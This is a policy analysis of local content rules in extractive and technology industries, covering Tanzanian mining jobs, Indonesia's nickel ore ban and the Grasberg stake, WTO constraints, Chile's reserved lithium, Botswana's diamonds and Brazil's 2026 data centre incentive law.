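In 2013, Tanzania's foreign-owned mines employed 8,785 people, of whom 823 were foreigners, all in skilled jobs. Replacing all the foreigners with Tanzanians would have given Tanzanians 823 more jobs in a country of about 50 million people. The whole mining sector covered by the census employed fewer than 20,000 people.

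Machines do most of the digging and hauling at a large mine, so most of the jobs require the skills to run or repair them. The census classed 7,779 Tanzanian workers at the foreign-owned mines as skilled, a group that included machine operatives as well as managers. These mines spent about 1,000 dollars per employee on training, compared with about 45 at Tanzanian-owned mines. People in the villages around the foreign-owned mines mostly got other work. Around the Bulyanhulu mine, a cooperative with more than 5,000 members supplied casual labourers for about 60 dollars a month, on contracts of two to twelve months.

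Mining provides about 1 to 2 per cent of a country's jobs, according to *Local Content Policies in the Mining Sector* (2018), a guide from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a Canadian think tank. Adding jobs at suppliers and in the shops where miners spend their wages brings the figure to between 3 and 15 per cent. Most of the jobs a government can hope for therefore depend on purchasing, where local content rules have worked least well. Data centres also employ few people once they are built, so a local hiring quota for one would cover few jobs.

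### Setting a target that workers can meet

IISD proposes that a government start with the goals for mining in its national development plan, then compare the workers the industry will need with those the country has. Only then should it set targets and decide whether "local" means the district, the region or the whole country. After that, it should choose policies that support the targets, and finally monitor results and forecast future needs.

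Whether a local hiring target is realistic depends on how the supply of qualified workers compares with the mine's demand. Suppose a mine needs 60 underground technicians and the country's colleges produce 15 suitable graduates a year. If all 60 must be citizens from the first day, 45 posts will be empty or filled by people who cannot do the job safely. A target of 15 in the first year, rising to 60 in the fourth, is achievable if the graduates stay. If half of them leave for better pay abroad, reaching 60 will take eight years.

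Mining companies in Tanzania struggled to recruit underground technicians, and Ramadhani and Maliti blame this partly on the conversion of technical colleges into universities that put academic degrees first. In 2017, the government set minimum levels of Tanzanian staff in its natural gas regulations. A year later, Ellis and McMillan reported that nobody had done a substantial quantitative study of whether Tanzanians had the skills the industry would need.

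An apprenticeship scheme was a more promising example. The two largest mining companies and the government set it up at two colleges in 2009, before the new mining law. Apprentices spent three months in class and six at a mine. About 500 had graduated by the time Lange and Kinyondo wrote, and 95 per cent of them had found work in mining or related industries. IISD classes such support as facilitative policy, and notes that countries tend to move from compulsory targets towards it as their workers and firms become more competitive.

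Tanzania's later rules were weakest on monitoring. Regulators still handled purchasing plans on paper, lacked the staff to audit many mines, and had no efficient way to check who owned a supplier. Companies also had to report on technology transfer, but the rules did not clearly define it. The mine that Ramadhani and Maliti studied listed its simulators for training truck drivers as technology transfer.

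## Indonesia: domestic processing, local ownership and trade law

Unlike Tanzania's purchasing rules, Indonesia's best-known rule governs what mining companies sell. This domestic processing requirement makes companies refine nickel ore in Indonesia before exporting it, and the government enforces it by banning exports of raw ore. Foreign companies, most of them Chinese, responded by building dozens of smelters there. Indonesia also acquired a majority of the Grasberg copper mine and blocked sales of the iPhone 16 until Apple promised to invest more. The European Union and the United States have used trade law and tariffs to oppose Indonesia's policies.

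### How the ore ban worked

Indonesia holds about 44 per cent of the world's nickel reserves, according to SOAS's *Indonesia's Nickel Boom* (2026). A 2009 law required mining companies to start refining within five years. *The (Un)intended Consequences of Export Restrictions*, by Bosker, van den Herik and colleagues, reports that investors did not believe the government would give up its export income, so when the export ban took effect in 2014 there was almost nowhere to sell the ore. Nickel ore output fell by 76 per cent in the first year and many mines closed. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, estimates that the government lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and that output recovered in 2018 or 2019.

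Before the ban, China had bought more than 80 per cent of Indonesia's nickel ore. Once the ore could not be exported, its price in Indonesia fell, so smelters there could buy it for less. Suppose a smelter uses a million tonnes of ore a year, which costs 50 dollars a tonne on the world market and 30 dollars in Indonesia. Building the smelter in Indonesia saves its owner 20 million dollars a year, or 200 million over ten years. The saving lasts only as long as the ban, which is why investors' doubts mattered so much.

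The government relaxed the ban in 2017, letting companies export some ore if they were building smelters. It restored the full ban in January 2020, two years ahead of schedule. By then Chinese companies had invested heavily. Output of ferronickel, an alloy of iron and nickel used in stainless steel, rose from 90,000 tonnes in 2013 to 2.38 million in 2021.

The 2014 ban also covered bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but it failed for that ore. Indonesia had less than 5 per cent of the world's bauxite reserves. Chinese buyers switched to Guinea, which offered ore of similar quality and price, and few companies saw a reason to build refineries in Indonesia. Bauxite output fell by 96 per cent in the first year. Each affected district lost around 1.5 per cent of its jobs, according to Erasmus School of Economics' *New research reveals when export bans backfire*, a summary of a later version of the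 same study. The contrast between bauxite and nickel is good evidence that the nickel ban worked because buyers had few other sources of ore.

### Exports, jobs and owners

Wardana (2026), in *Indonesia's Nickel Export Ban*, gives export values for the main products, in billions of dollars.

| Product | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel ore | 1.1 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Ferronickel | 2.6 | 13.6 | 14.1 |
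| Nickel matte (a semi-refined product) | 0.8 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Other intermediate products | not given | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 20.1 | 21.2 |

Exports more than quadrupled in three years and then almost stopped growing. Indonesia had helped to create an oversupply of nickel, which cost more than 40,000 dollars a tonne at its 2022 peak and about 15,000 in early 2025. Fortune (2025) reported at that point that some Indonesian smelters were probably losing money. Export totals also overstate what the country earned, because they include the cost of imported inputs and the profits of foreign owners.

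The job gains were local. Bosker and colleagues compared 15 nickel-mining and nine bauxite-mining districts with the rest of the country, using labour surveys from 2009 to 2023, and found more jobs in the nickel districts, in services and the public sector as well as in factories. According to the Erasmus summary, a typical district gained thousands of jobs. The industrial park at Morowali, on the island of Sulawesi, is the largest of its kind and employs 90,000 people. Pay there and elsewhere in the industry follows the same pattern as at the Tanzanian mine. Wardana reports that Indonesian workers earn 3 to 7 million rupiah a month and Chinese supervisors more than 25 million.

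Chinese companies control about 75 per cent of Indonesia's refining capacity. Indonesian owners and other foreigners hold the rest in roughly equal shares. About 94 per cent of ferronickel exports, by value, go to China. Indonesia therefore still depends on China, although it now sells a more valuable product.

SOAS concludes that Indonesia did not attach conditions strong enough to secure meaningful technology transfer. Norway required foreign oil companies to train their future replacements, whereas Indonesia, which had at least as much bargaining power in nickel, used it to get smelters built.

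### Who paid for the smelters

In the example above, the 20 million dollars the smelter saves each year comes from the mining company, which would otherwise have sold its ore for 50 dollars a tonne. As with any cost premium, the treasury bears part of the loss, and at a tax rate of 22 per cent its share is 4.4 million dollars a year. It could recover this by taxing the smelter's larger profit, but many smelters have tax holidays of 15 to 20 years. CETEx, a research centre, finds that a few Chinese-Indonesian groups of smelters can now dictate the price of ore to the miners.

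Indonesia may not have needed to offer tax holidays. The Diplomat (2025) argues that cheap ore and subsidised coal were what attracted Chinese investors. Tsingshan, the largest of them, has put nearly 10 billion dollars into Indonesia since 2015 and can go 20 years without paying income tax. Once the ban was in place, steelmakers that needed the ore had to invest in Indonesia even without a tax holiday.

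Government revenue has still risen. SOAS reports a tenfold increase in tax from nickel processing, and CETEx finds higher revenue for both the national and regional governments. These findings don't show how much Indonesia would have collected with shorter tax holidays, or with a tax on ore exports instead of the ban.

### Pollution and the net benefit

Coal-fired power stations supply most of the smelters' electricity. Estimates of the resulting greenhouse gas emissions vary widely. SOAS cites 170 million tonnes for nickel smelting in 2023, while Wardana gives about 15 million for the major producers. The two figures probably cover different plants and processes, so either could mislead if quoted alone.

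Accidents at smelters killed 107 people between 2019 and 2025, 21 of them in one furnace explosion at Morowali in December 2023. In Bahodopi, around the park, recorded respiratory infections rose from 13,000 to 55,500 in a year, though population growth may explain part of the increase. *Causal Attribution of Coastal Water Clarity Degradation to Nickel Processing Expansion* (2026) dates a sharp decline in water clarity off Morowali to May 2019 and attributes it to the park. The paper had no measurements taken in the water, and clarity was already declining slowly before that date.

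A full account of the ban would be roughly

net benefit = extra wages + local owners' profits + extra tax − ore discount to foreign smelters − subsidies − damage from pollution

where extra wages are those above what the workers would have earned elsewhere. The existing studies cover only some of these items. Bosker and colleagues measure jobs, and the Erasmus summary warns that environmental damage may outweigh the gain.

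In *Nickel, Steel and Cars*, a World Bank paper, Kee and Xie (2025) study firms further down the supply chain that make cars, pipes and machinery from steel. They estimate that from 2011 to 2020, the share of export value that came from Indonesia rose by 5.6 per cent in steel-using industries relative to others, which implies a rise of about 1.1 per cent for all exports. But firms in these industries became smaller on average. Kee and Xie attribute this to cheap nickel, which made steel cheap enough for weak firms to survive. When they visited Indonesian companies in 2025, they found that manufacturers still relied heavily on imported steel, more than ten years after the first ban.

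The government had also hoped to make batteries for electric cars, but forcing companies to process its ore doesn't create demand for nickel. Nearly half of the world's electric cars now use a type of battery that contains no nickel, and in 2024 Hyundai and LG cancelled a $1.1 billion battery cell plant in Indonesia.

### A majority of the Grasberg mine

Grasberg, in the mountains of Papua, is one of the world's largest copper and gold mines. The American company Freeport-McMoRan ran it under a 1991 contract that expired in 2021 and allowed for two ten-year extensions. The open pit was running out, and Freeport had to invest billions of dollars underground, but it would not do so without knowing that it could stay. This made Freeport's position in the obsolescing bargain weaker than usual, because it also had a new investment that it could not delay.

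In January 2017 the government barred mining companies from exporting copper concentrate, which is partly processed ore, unless they exchanged their old contracts for a new type of licence. The licence required a foreign owner to sell a 51 per cent stake to Indonesians and to build a smelter. Freeport's exports stopped for about three months. The company cut output, laid off workers and threatened to take Indonesia to arbitration, but in August it agreed in principle to sell the 51 per cent stake.

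The two sides then argued about the price. Freeport wanted a valuation that included the mine's earnings until 2041, while officials did not want to pay for copper they regarded as the country's own. In December 2018 the state mining company, now called MIND ID, paid $3.85 billion, which it had borrowed on the bond market.

Most of the money went to another foreign company. Rio Tinto had a claim on 40 per cent of the mine's output from 2022, and 3.5 billion dollars bought that claim and turned it into shares. The new shares shrank every older holding to 60 per cent of its former size. The state's existing 9.36 per cent became 5.6 per cent. It bought another 9.36 per cent from Freeport for 350 million dollars, which also became 5.6 per cent, so the state's total was

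40 + 5.6 + 5.6 = 51.2 per cent

Freeport's shareholding fell from 90.6 to 48.8 per cent, but its share of future output fell only from about 54 to 49 per cent, because it had already promised 40 per cent of that output to Rio Tinto.

Freeport also kept control of operations at Grasberg under the shareholders' agreement, whereas Nigeria's transfers of oil fields often brought in a new operator with different political connections. Freeport still includes the whole mining company in its accounts as a subsidiary. It received mining rights until 2031, with an extension to 2041 if it built the smelter. Indonesia gained about half the dividends, seats on the boards and a say in major plans. A tenth of the shares was earmarked for governments in Papua.

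A state that pays full value for a share gains nothing at first, because it is exchanging cash for future dividends worth the same amount. It gains only if it bought cheaply or if the business later does better than expected. Copper and gold prices have risen a lot since 2018, so Indonesia's purchase has probably been profitable. A higher tax on the mine would have raised money without a loan, but Freeport would have resisted that too.

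### What trade law forbids

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict several of these policies. Its rules on goods forbid governments from treating imported products worse than domestic ones, and its agreement on investment measures bans requirements to buy or use local goods, even if the requirement is only a condition for a tax break. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade bans most export restrictions other than taxes.

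| Condition on a foreign company | Position under WTO rules |
|---|---|
| Buy a set share of goods locally | Forbidden, with an exception for the government's own purchases |
| Process raw material before exporting it | Forbidden, apart from narrow exceptions such as a temporary critical shortage |
| Pay a tax on raw exports | Allowed, unless the country has promised otherwise |
| Hire citizens, sell shares to local owners or do research locally | Outside the rules on goods, though a country's promises on services may limit them |

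Trade rules are enforced only when another government brings a case. Indonesia lost one in 1998 over tax breaks for cars with local parts, and Brazil later lost one over its technology incentives. Norway's old preference for its own suppliers would also have been vulnerable to a challenge, but Tanzania's hiring rules are much less so.

### The nickel case

The European Union complained to the WTO about the nickel ban in November 2019 because its stainless steel makers wanted the ore. The complaint also covered a scheme that exempted companies from import duty if they used domestic goods, according to the United States Trade Representative's page *Measures Relating to Raw Materials*. A WTO panel reported on 30 November 2022 that both the ban and the processing requirement broke Article XI.

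Indonesia had argued that the ban prevented a critical shortage and that it needed the ban to enforce its own laws, according to The Jakarta Post's *Will Indonesia's appeal of WTO nickel dispute fall into a void* (2022). The panel rejected both defences. On the first, it found that Indonesia had not shown that the ban was temporary or that it prevented a critical shortage.

Indonesia appealed within days. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments. A panel's ruling takes effect only when WTO members adopt it, and they can't adopt it during an appeal, so an appeal now suspends a ruling indefinitely. According to SOAS, the case was still unresolved in January 2026. By then the smelters had been running for years.

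The European Union proposed settling the dispute through a stopgap appeals arrangement that some WTO members have joined, but Indonesia declined, saying it preferred the normal procedure. The EU's position was awkward because it had appealed two rulings that Indonesia had won, over duties on biodiesel and stainless steel, as The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia rebuffs EU WTO dispute workaround amid appellate void* (2025) reports.

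Unable to enforce its demands, Europe has since turned to negotiation. The trade agreement it concluded with Indonesia in September 2025 explicitly limits export restrictions on raw materials, according to Wardana. In late November 2026 lawyers were still checking the text, and neither the European Parliament nor Indonesia had ratified it. Antara News' *US tariffs accelerate Indonesia-EU trade deal, Airlangga says* (2026) reports that the two sides have also discussed European access to Indonesian nickel. The products named were already processed, and Indonesia wanted investment in return.

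### The iPhone 16

Indonesia also applies local content rules to technology. By 2024 it required phones for fast mobile networks to have at least 40 per cent local content before they could go on sale. Companies could meet the requirement by making phones locally, developing software there, or investing in training and research. Samsung and several Chinese brands assembled phones in Indonesia. Apple had no factory there and relied on academies that taught people to write apps.

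In October 2024 the industry ministry refused to certify the iPhone 16, saying that Apple had invested about 1.48 trillion rupiah of the 1.71 trillion it had promised, a shortfall of around 15 million dollars. Apple reportedly offered 10 million dollars, then 100 million, but the ministry wanted more. Apple later proposed a factory, run by its supplier Luxshare, to make its AirTag tracking devices. The ministry at first objected that an AirTag is not part of a phone.

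The two sides settled in February 2025. Apple's commitments, which officials valued at more than 300 million dollars, included component manufacturing, a research centre and training. The phone went on sale in April. Apple did not have to make iPhones in Indonesia, so the 40 per cent on its certificate reflects its agreed investment and is a poor measure of how much of the phone is Indonesian.

Within five months, the ministry won a commitment from Apple worth roughly twenty times the original shortfall. It could do so because customs officers can keep a phone out of shops and Apple wanted to sell to a country of about 280 million people. To put the same pressure on a company offering an AI model online, a government would have to block access to the service.

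### The American exemption

Indonesia agreed to give up much of this leverage over American companies. In a joint statement of July 2025, which The American Presidency Project reproduces, it promised to address trade barriers, including by exempting American companies and goods from local content requirements. In return, the United States would charge a 19 per cent tariff on Indonesian goods instead of the 32 per cent it had threatened. An Indonesian investment official said afterwards that Apple and Luxshare remained committed to the AirTag factory, according to APSN (2025), which republishes news about Indonesia.

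The presidents of Indonesia and the United States signed a document confirming the deal on 19 February 2026. The text of the agreement, in the World Trade Institute's *Indonesia* (2026), states that "Indonesia shall exempt U.S. companies and U.S. goods from local content requirements." A separate article bars Indonesia from making Americans hand over technology or source code as a condition of doing business, except where the government is the buyer. Under that article, Indonesia could not make an American AI company's licence depend on sharing a model with local researchers, though a ministry buying AI services could still ask for this in its contract.

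Indonesia also promised to remove restrictions on exporting critical minerals to the United States, which would undo part of the nickel policy.

The exemption does not yet bind Indonesia because the agreement is not in force, although the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called it finalised. The agreement takes effect 90 days after both governments certify that they have completed their legal procedures. Indonesia had not certified this when DFDL, a law firm, published its note *US Indonesia Trade Deal* in the second half of 2026. Indonesia's parliament wants a thorough review first. In October, Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still described the agreement as "proposed".

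The American side of the bargain has become uncertain too. The day after the signing, the US Supreme Court ruled that the law behind the 32 per cent threat does not allow a president to impose tariffs. The government then used other legal grounds to charge an extra 10 per cent on Indonesian goods from 24 July, citing Indonesia's enforcement of rules on forced labour. On 25 November it proposed a new tariff of up to 18 per cent, which is not yet final, citing among other reasons Indonesia's policy of processing raw materials at home, according to Antara News' *Indonesia to pursue dialogue with US over proposed 18 percent tariff* (2026).

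If the agreement takes effect, it will have no judges to settle disputes. Either side may withdraw on 30 days' notice, and a side that thinks the other has broken its promises may act under its own law, which for the United States means raising tariffs. The threat of tariffs may be more effective than the WTO ruling, because Indonesia sold $31 billion of goods to the United States in 2025 and cannot suspend a tariff by appealing.

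The exemption could also spread. WTO members must generally treat one another's goods as well as they treat any other country's, so Japan or the European Union could ask for the same waiver. If they got it, Indonesia's local content rule would apply mainly to its own firms.

### Deals that bind other countries

Several older trade agreements already in force forbid such conditions. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific pact whose members include Chile, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and Vietnam, bans governments from requiring a given percentage of domestic content or the transfer of technology as a condition of investment. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has similar bans. Both let members list exceptions, and Malaysia used this to protect some purchasing preferences of its state oil company, Petronas. A country that wants to keep such a policy has to list it before signing, which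 is difficult for an industry that hardly exists yet.

The United States has also signed newer agreements on the Indonesian model, including ones with Malaysia and Cambodia in October 2025. Like Indonesia's, they become binding only after both sides complete their legal procedures. Malaysia's agreement has the same ban on demanding technology in return for market access. In it, Malaysia also promises not to make American social media and cloud companies pay part of their local revenue into a Malaysian fund. Cloud companies run many of the data centres used for AI.

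## Chile and Botswana: reserving part of the output for local buyers

Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore. Chile let its lithium miners export most of their output, but required them to offer up to a quarter of it at a preferential price to companies that would turn it into battery materials in Chile. The government chose five projects in 2018 and 2023, and the companies behind all five withdrew. The same contracts did raise large sums in royalties. In Botswana, local companies did buy the diamonds reserved for them, though the cutting industry those diamonds support is small.

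### What the lithium contracts require

Corfo, Chile's state development agency, owns mining rights in the Salar de Atacama, a salt flat where the American company Albemarle and the Chilean company SQM pump lithium-rich brine. Both companies wanted permission to extract more, which gave Corfo bargaining power.

Albemarle's 2016 contract sets the reserved share at up to 25 per cent of the company's theoretical production capacity, according to Corfo's summary, *Anexo Convenio Básico Rockwood/Albemarle* (2017). SQM's 2018 contract requires the company to offer 15 per cent of capacity at first, according to Corfo's *Selection Process Of Specialized Producers Of Lithium Products With Added Value*. Once Corfo has allocated all of that, the share rises by 2.5 percentage points a year to 25 per cent.

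To find SQM's preferential price, Corfo takes the company's exports over the last six months, picks out the cheapest 20 per cent by volume and averages their prices. The result applies for the following month. Corfo worked out what buyers would have paid in June 2022, in dollars per tonne:

| Product | Average export price | Preferential price |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium carbonate, battery grade | 23,735 | 5,953 |
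| Lithium carbonate, technical grade | 39,288 | 10,660 |
| Lithium hydroxide, battery grade | 15,328 | 9,109 |

One factory could receive up to 11,244 tonnes of lithium carbonate a year, which would have saved its owner about 200 million dollars annually at the battery-grade prices in the table. The owner could have made the same money by reselling the lithium without building a factory, so the contract forbids buyers to resell it as carbonate, hydroxide or chloride. An inspector can check this by comparing the lithium a factory buys with the lithium in the products it sells. It is harder to stop a company from doing only the minimum processing that qualifies.

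SQM also had an incentive to refuse these sales. If it refuses to sell to an approved buyer, it owes Corfo 3 per cent of the value of the missed sale. On a full allocation at the June 2022 price, that would have been 2 million dollars, against 200 million gained by selling the lithium at the average export price. A separate 10 million dollar penalty for failing to offer the preferential price at all would not have changed the comparison much. The main deterrent was the buyer's right to claim damages as well.

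The state pays for part of the discount. Albemarle owes Corfo a royalty of 40 per cent on the part of the carbonate price above 10,000 dollars a tonne. If Corfo charges the royalty on the discounted price, every 1,000 dollars taken off the part of the price above that level costs Corfo 400 dollars, and the treasury loses some tax on the other 600.

### Why the discount can disappear

Because the formula uses prices from the previous six months, the discount depends on whether prices are rising or falling. Suppose SQM exports the same tonnage every month, and the price rises by 2,000 dollars a month from 12,000 to 22,000. The cheapest fifth of those exports averages about 12,300 dollars. The next month the market price is 24,000, so a local buyer pays about half of it. If the price instead falls from 24,000 to 14,000, the cheapest fifth averages about 14,300. The next month the market price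 is 12,000, so the local buyer pays nearly a fifth more than that.

Actual exports include sales under older contracts at very different prices, so the discount is less regular than this. But the offer looks best in a boom, when companies are deciding whether to apply, and may be worth little by the time they have built a factory.

### The winners of 2018

Corfo's first tender offered Albemarle's lithium. In March 2018 it chose the Chilean company Molymet, China's Sichuan Fulin, and a joint venture between Samsung's battery company and the South Korean steelmaker Posco. Laing reported for Reuters that the three planned to invest a total of 754 million dollars.

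Corfo had promised more lithium than it could deliver. The three projects needed 28,496 tonnes a year, while Albemarle had to supply about 16,000, according to *How lithium-rich Chile botched a plan to attract battery makers*, a Reuters investigation carried by Mining Weekly. Corfo recognised in a memo from the month of the award that there was enough for either Fulin and Molymet or Posco and Samsung, but not for all three projects. Corfo was counting on Albemarle to expand faster. In September regulators rejected the expansion because the company had not shown that it could produce the extra lithium without straining water supplies.

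A second problem was that Posco and Samsung needed 14,231 tonnes of lithium hydroxide, and Albemarle made only carbonate in Chile. The contract did not oblige Albemarle to make hydroxide. Talks about making it collapsed in June 2019, and Posco left.

Meanwhile, Corfo and Albemarle disputed the price. The 2016 contract set it at the lowest export price of the previous six months, which could mean the single cheapest sale or an average of several cheap ones. In October 2018 Corfo said it would seek arbitration because Albemarle had not made a "serious" offer. Albemarle replied that it had made several, and later accused Corfo of misleading the battery makers about how the price would be calculated. Fastmarkets' *Albemarle resolves preferential pricing dispute with Chile's Corfo* reports that they settled in January 2019. They did not publish the terms.

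Molymet withdrew in July without giving a reason. Fulin was the last to withdraw, according to Mining Weekly's *China's Fulin drops plan to build battery parts in Chile*. The shortage does not fully explain these two withdrawals, because the companies needed only about 14,300 tonnes between them and Posco's departure had freed the rest. The months lost to the price dispute may have mattered more.

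### BYD and Tsingshan

Corfo next offered SQM's lithium. In 2023 it chose the Chinese carmaker BYD, which planned a $290 million factory for cathode material, the most expensive component of a battery cell. It also chose a subsidiary of Tsingshan, the largest Chinese investor in Indonesian nickel, which planned to spend $233 million. Together they promised nearly 1,200 jobs, but both had withdrawn by May 2025, according to *BYD and Tsingshan scrap plans for Chile lithium plants*.

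Corfo blamed the fall in lithium prices. Company executives did too, but they also blamed Corfo. In Plusmining's *Chinese firms cancel two key government projects to industrialize lithium*, which reposts a Chilean newspaper article, one executive says that Corfo refused to change the formula even though buying lithium in China would have been cheaper. Another complained that the government would allocate no more than 50 hectares, too little for the industrial park that would have made the factory profitable. According to GMT8 Press' *BYD Chile executive confirmed that the company has abandoned its local lithium* (2026), BYD's head in Chile said in January 2026 that the company never got as far as applying for permits because official replies were so slow.

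The underlying problem was the cost of building in Chile. Daniel Jiménez, a lithium consultant, says a similar plant in China needs a third of the capital. The Chilean plant would also have had to import iron phosphate from China, in about three times the quantity of lithium, and then ship the finished material back.

By Jiménez's ratio, BYD's factory would have cost about 193 million dollars more in Chile than in China. SQM's contract with Corfo ends in 2030, so a factory that opened at the start of 2026 would have had five years of discounted lithium. Ignoring interest, BYD would have needed a discount of about 3,400 dollars a tonne to recover the extra cost in that time. CNN Chile's *Cochilco* (2026) reports that the August 2026 price of lithium carbonate, 19,525 dollars a tonne, was more than double the 2025 level. The 2025 price was therefore below 10,000 dollars, and the discount would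 have had to exceed a third of that every year. One applicant asked Corfo what it would do for producers after 2030.

A local factory therefore makes sense only if

discount per tonne × tonnes used > extra yearly cost of producing locally

Reserving a share of output helps a country only if its firms can use that share. The same is true of the 10 per cent capacity rule in Brazil's 2026 data centre law. Indonesia had smelters to use its ore because companies could not buy that ore outside the country. But a battery maker in China can buy Chilean lithium without moving to Chile, and shipping it costs little because the miners have already refined it.

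Corfo has since changed the terms. In *International Call for Specialized Producers of Lithium Products with Added Value* (Benavente, 2025), it offered Albemarle's lithium until 2043, starting at 9,599 tonnes a year and rising to 15,998. Over 17 years, a discount of only about 1,000 dollars a tonne would cover the extra cost of a factory like BYD's. The buyer and Albemarle may also agree on a different price formula. Unlike BYD and Tsingshan, new buyers must post performance bonds, which they forfeit if they do not deliver. They must also invest at least 2,000 dollars per tonne of lithium, which makes token processing harder but is far below the 26,000 dollars per tonne that BYD had planned.

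### Royalties and research money

The royalty in Albemarle's contract rises in steps, from 6.8 per cent on the first 4,000 dollars of the carbonate price to 40 per cent on anything above 10,000. At a price of 8,000 dollars Corfo receives about 870 dollars a tonne, or 11 per cent. At 20,000 dollars it receives about 5,400, or 27 per cent. (Corfo charges the lowest rate only on output above a guaranteed minimum, so the true figures are slightly lower.)

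The steep scale brought in much more money when prices recovered. Albemarle and Novandino, SQM's joint venture with the state copper company Codelco, paid Corfo almost 800 million dollars in the first half of 2026, more than five times as much as a year earlier (Vera 2026, *Aportes por litio a Corfo se quintuplican en el primer semestre*). The government expected more than 1.2 billion for the full year. In 2017 Corfo had projected that royalties on Albemarle's extra quota would bring in 739 million dollars over 27 years. Although that projection covers only one company, it shows how little of the boom Corfo had expected.

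Governments also have to police royalty payments, because royalties depend on the price a company declares. Bloomberg Tax's *Storing the Power, Losing the Profit* discusses allegations that Albemarle underpriced its exports, which averaged 8,984 dollars a tonne in 2017, compared with 11,169 for SQM's. According to Mining Weekly's *Chile gives Albemarle option to boost lithium quota*, Corfo complained in 2021 that Albemarle had underpaid its royalties, and the company later settled for 15 million dollars. Even so, Corfo collected most of the money, and it didn't need to attract any factories to do so.

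Albemarle must also pay for research in Chile. The 2016 contract raised its contribution from 2 million dollars a year to between 6 and 12.4 million, mostly to develop technical skills in the mining region of Antofagasta. Corfo distributes the money from Albemarle and SQM. In 2021 it chose a consortium led by an American non-profit, Associated Universities, to run a clean technology institute funded by SQM's contributions. The Chilean universities that had lost objected strongly. In January 2024 Corfo offered about 30 million dollars from the two companies' contracts for three research challenges, including ways to make lithium metal in Chile, according to Mediabanco (2024).

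These records cover only the money offered, not what the researchers achieved. Norway's research agreements worked partly because the oil companies that paid for the research had fields nearby where they could use it. Companies in Atacama can likewise use research on extracting lithium, but few can use research on lithium metal or batteries until somebody builds the factories that Corfo has failed to attract.

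### Botswana's diamonds

Botswana owned a share of its diamond mining before it reserved diamonds for local buyers. The government and De Beers each own half of Debswana, which runs the country's main diamond mines, and the state receives about four-fifths of Debswana's profits through dividends, taxes and royalties. It also owns 15 per cent of De Beers. Any benefits from reserving diamonds therefore come on top of large public revenues.

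After the 2005 licence renewal, De Beers and Botswana's government set up a joint company to sort diamonds and sell some of them to cutting firms with factories in the country. The main attraction for these firms was a regular supply of good stones, which cutters elsewhere compete for, so Botswana did not need to offer a discount as Chile did. A firm that wants to stay on the list of buyers also has a reason not to resell its stones uncut.

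Diamond cutting in Botswana employed only about 3,000 to 4,000 people at its busiest, and several factories closed in the middle of the 2010s. India cuts most of the world's diamonds at much lower cost. Suppose cutting costs 100 dollars a carat in Botswana and 40 in India. The gap is a fifth of the value of stones worth 300 dollars a carat, but only about 1 per cent for stones worth 5,000, so cutting in Botswana makes sense mainly for large, valuable diamonds. Reserving more small stones would not create many lasting jobs.

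Under a 2011 agreement, De Beers moved its international diamond sales from London to Gaborone, Botswana's capital, in 2013. Buyers from around the world then had to travel there, even for stones mined in other countries. De Beers could meet the agreement's condition by moving its own sorters and sales staff, without finding a local manufacturer who could compete with Indian ones.

The same agreement let a new state company, Okavango Diamond Company, buy 10 per cent of Debswana's output, a share that later rose to 25 per cent. Okavango sells mainly by auction, and foreigners can bid, so its share does little to guarantee work for local cutters. But the auctions help the government check the prices De Beers pays for the rest.

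The agreement that the government and De Beers signed in February 2025 raises Okavango's share to 30 per cent for five years and 40 per cent for the next five. If they extend the agreement for another five years, the share rises to 50 per cent. The agreement also extends Debswana's mining licences to 2054 and commits De Beers to pay into a development fund, starting with a billion pula (about 75 million dollars).

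By then the diamond market had slumped because of weak demand in China and competition from much cheaper laboratory-grown stones. Debswana's sales fell by about half in 2024, and Botswana's economy shrank by about 3 per cent. Debswana planned to cut its 2025 output to about 15 million carats, roughly 40 per cent below 2023. In such a market, a larger share of the output is worth less and carries more risk. If Okavango buys stones for 100 million dollars and prices fall by 10 per cent before the auction, it loses 10 million dollars that De Beers would have lost if it had bought the stones. De Beers' main owner, the mining company Anglo American, had announced in 2024 that it would give up De Beers, and in 2025 Botswana's government said it wanted a controlling stake.

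## Brazil's 2026 data centre law

In 2026 Brazil reserved part of the output of data centres for domestic customers, much as Chile had done with lithium. Law 15.504, which the president signed on 15 September, created Redata, a scheme that suspends federal taxes on the equipment companies buy for data centres. In return, a company must supply at least 10 per cent of its computing services to the Brazilian market or pay for extra research. It must also meet conditions on research spending, electricity and water.

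Oil companies in Brazil accepted percentage targets because they wanted Brazilian oil, but a company can build a data centre there without joining Redata if it pays the normal taxes. Companies will therefore not apply if the conditions cost them more than the tax relief is worth, and the treasury in effect pays for whatever the conditions achieve.

### From lapsed measure to law

A Brazilian president can issue a provisional measure, which has the force of law at once but lapses unless Congress approves it within about four months. The government created Redata this way in September 2025. According to *PM 1,318* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, companies had to apply to the federal tax authority and prove that they met the requirements. Senado Notícias' *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026) reports that the measure lacked support in Congress,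 which never voted on it. José Guimarães, then the government's leader in the Chamber of Deputies, put the same scheme into an ordinary bill, which the Chamber passed on 25 February 2026.

The bill then waited six months in the Senate. Senators proposed 39 amendments, including one on local content, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 278, de 2026* (2026), the official record. Cid Gomes, the senator in charge of the bill, rejected that amendment and most of the others. He changed only the wording, because a change of substance would have sent the bill back to the Chamber, which had little time left to vote on it (Senado Notícias' *Incentivo para instalação de data centers no Brasil é aprovado pelo Senado* (2026)). The Senate passed the bill on 1 September without sending it to committees.

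Two days later both chambers passed a second bill, which exempts Redata from legal limits on new tax breaks. The exemption applies only if the annual budget includes the cost and the government can still meet its fiscal target.

### What the company gets and what it owes

Redata suspends four taxes on servers, chips and other information technology that a company installs in its own data centre: import duty, IPI (a tax on manufactured products), and PIS and Cofins (levies on companies' revenue that also apply to imports). The February bill, reproduced in Receita Federal's *Nota Cetad/Coest nº 013* (2026), turned the suspension into a permanent exemption once the company had installed the equipment and met its obligations on research, power and water. A Brazilian manufacturer with a contract to supply a qualifying data centre could also buy its components free of these taxes.

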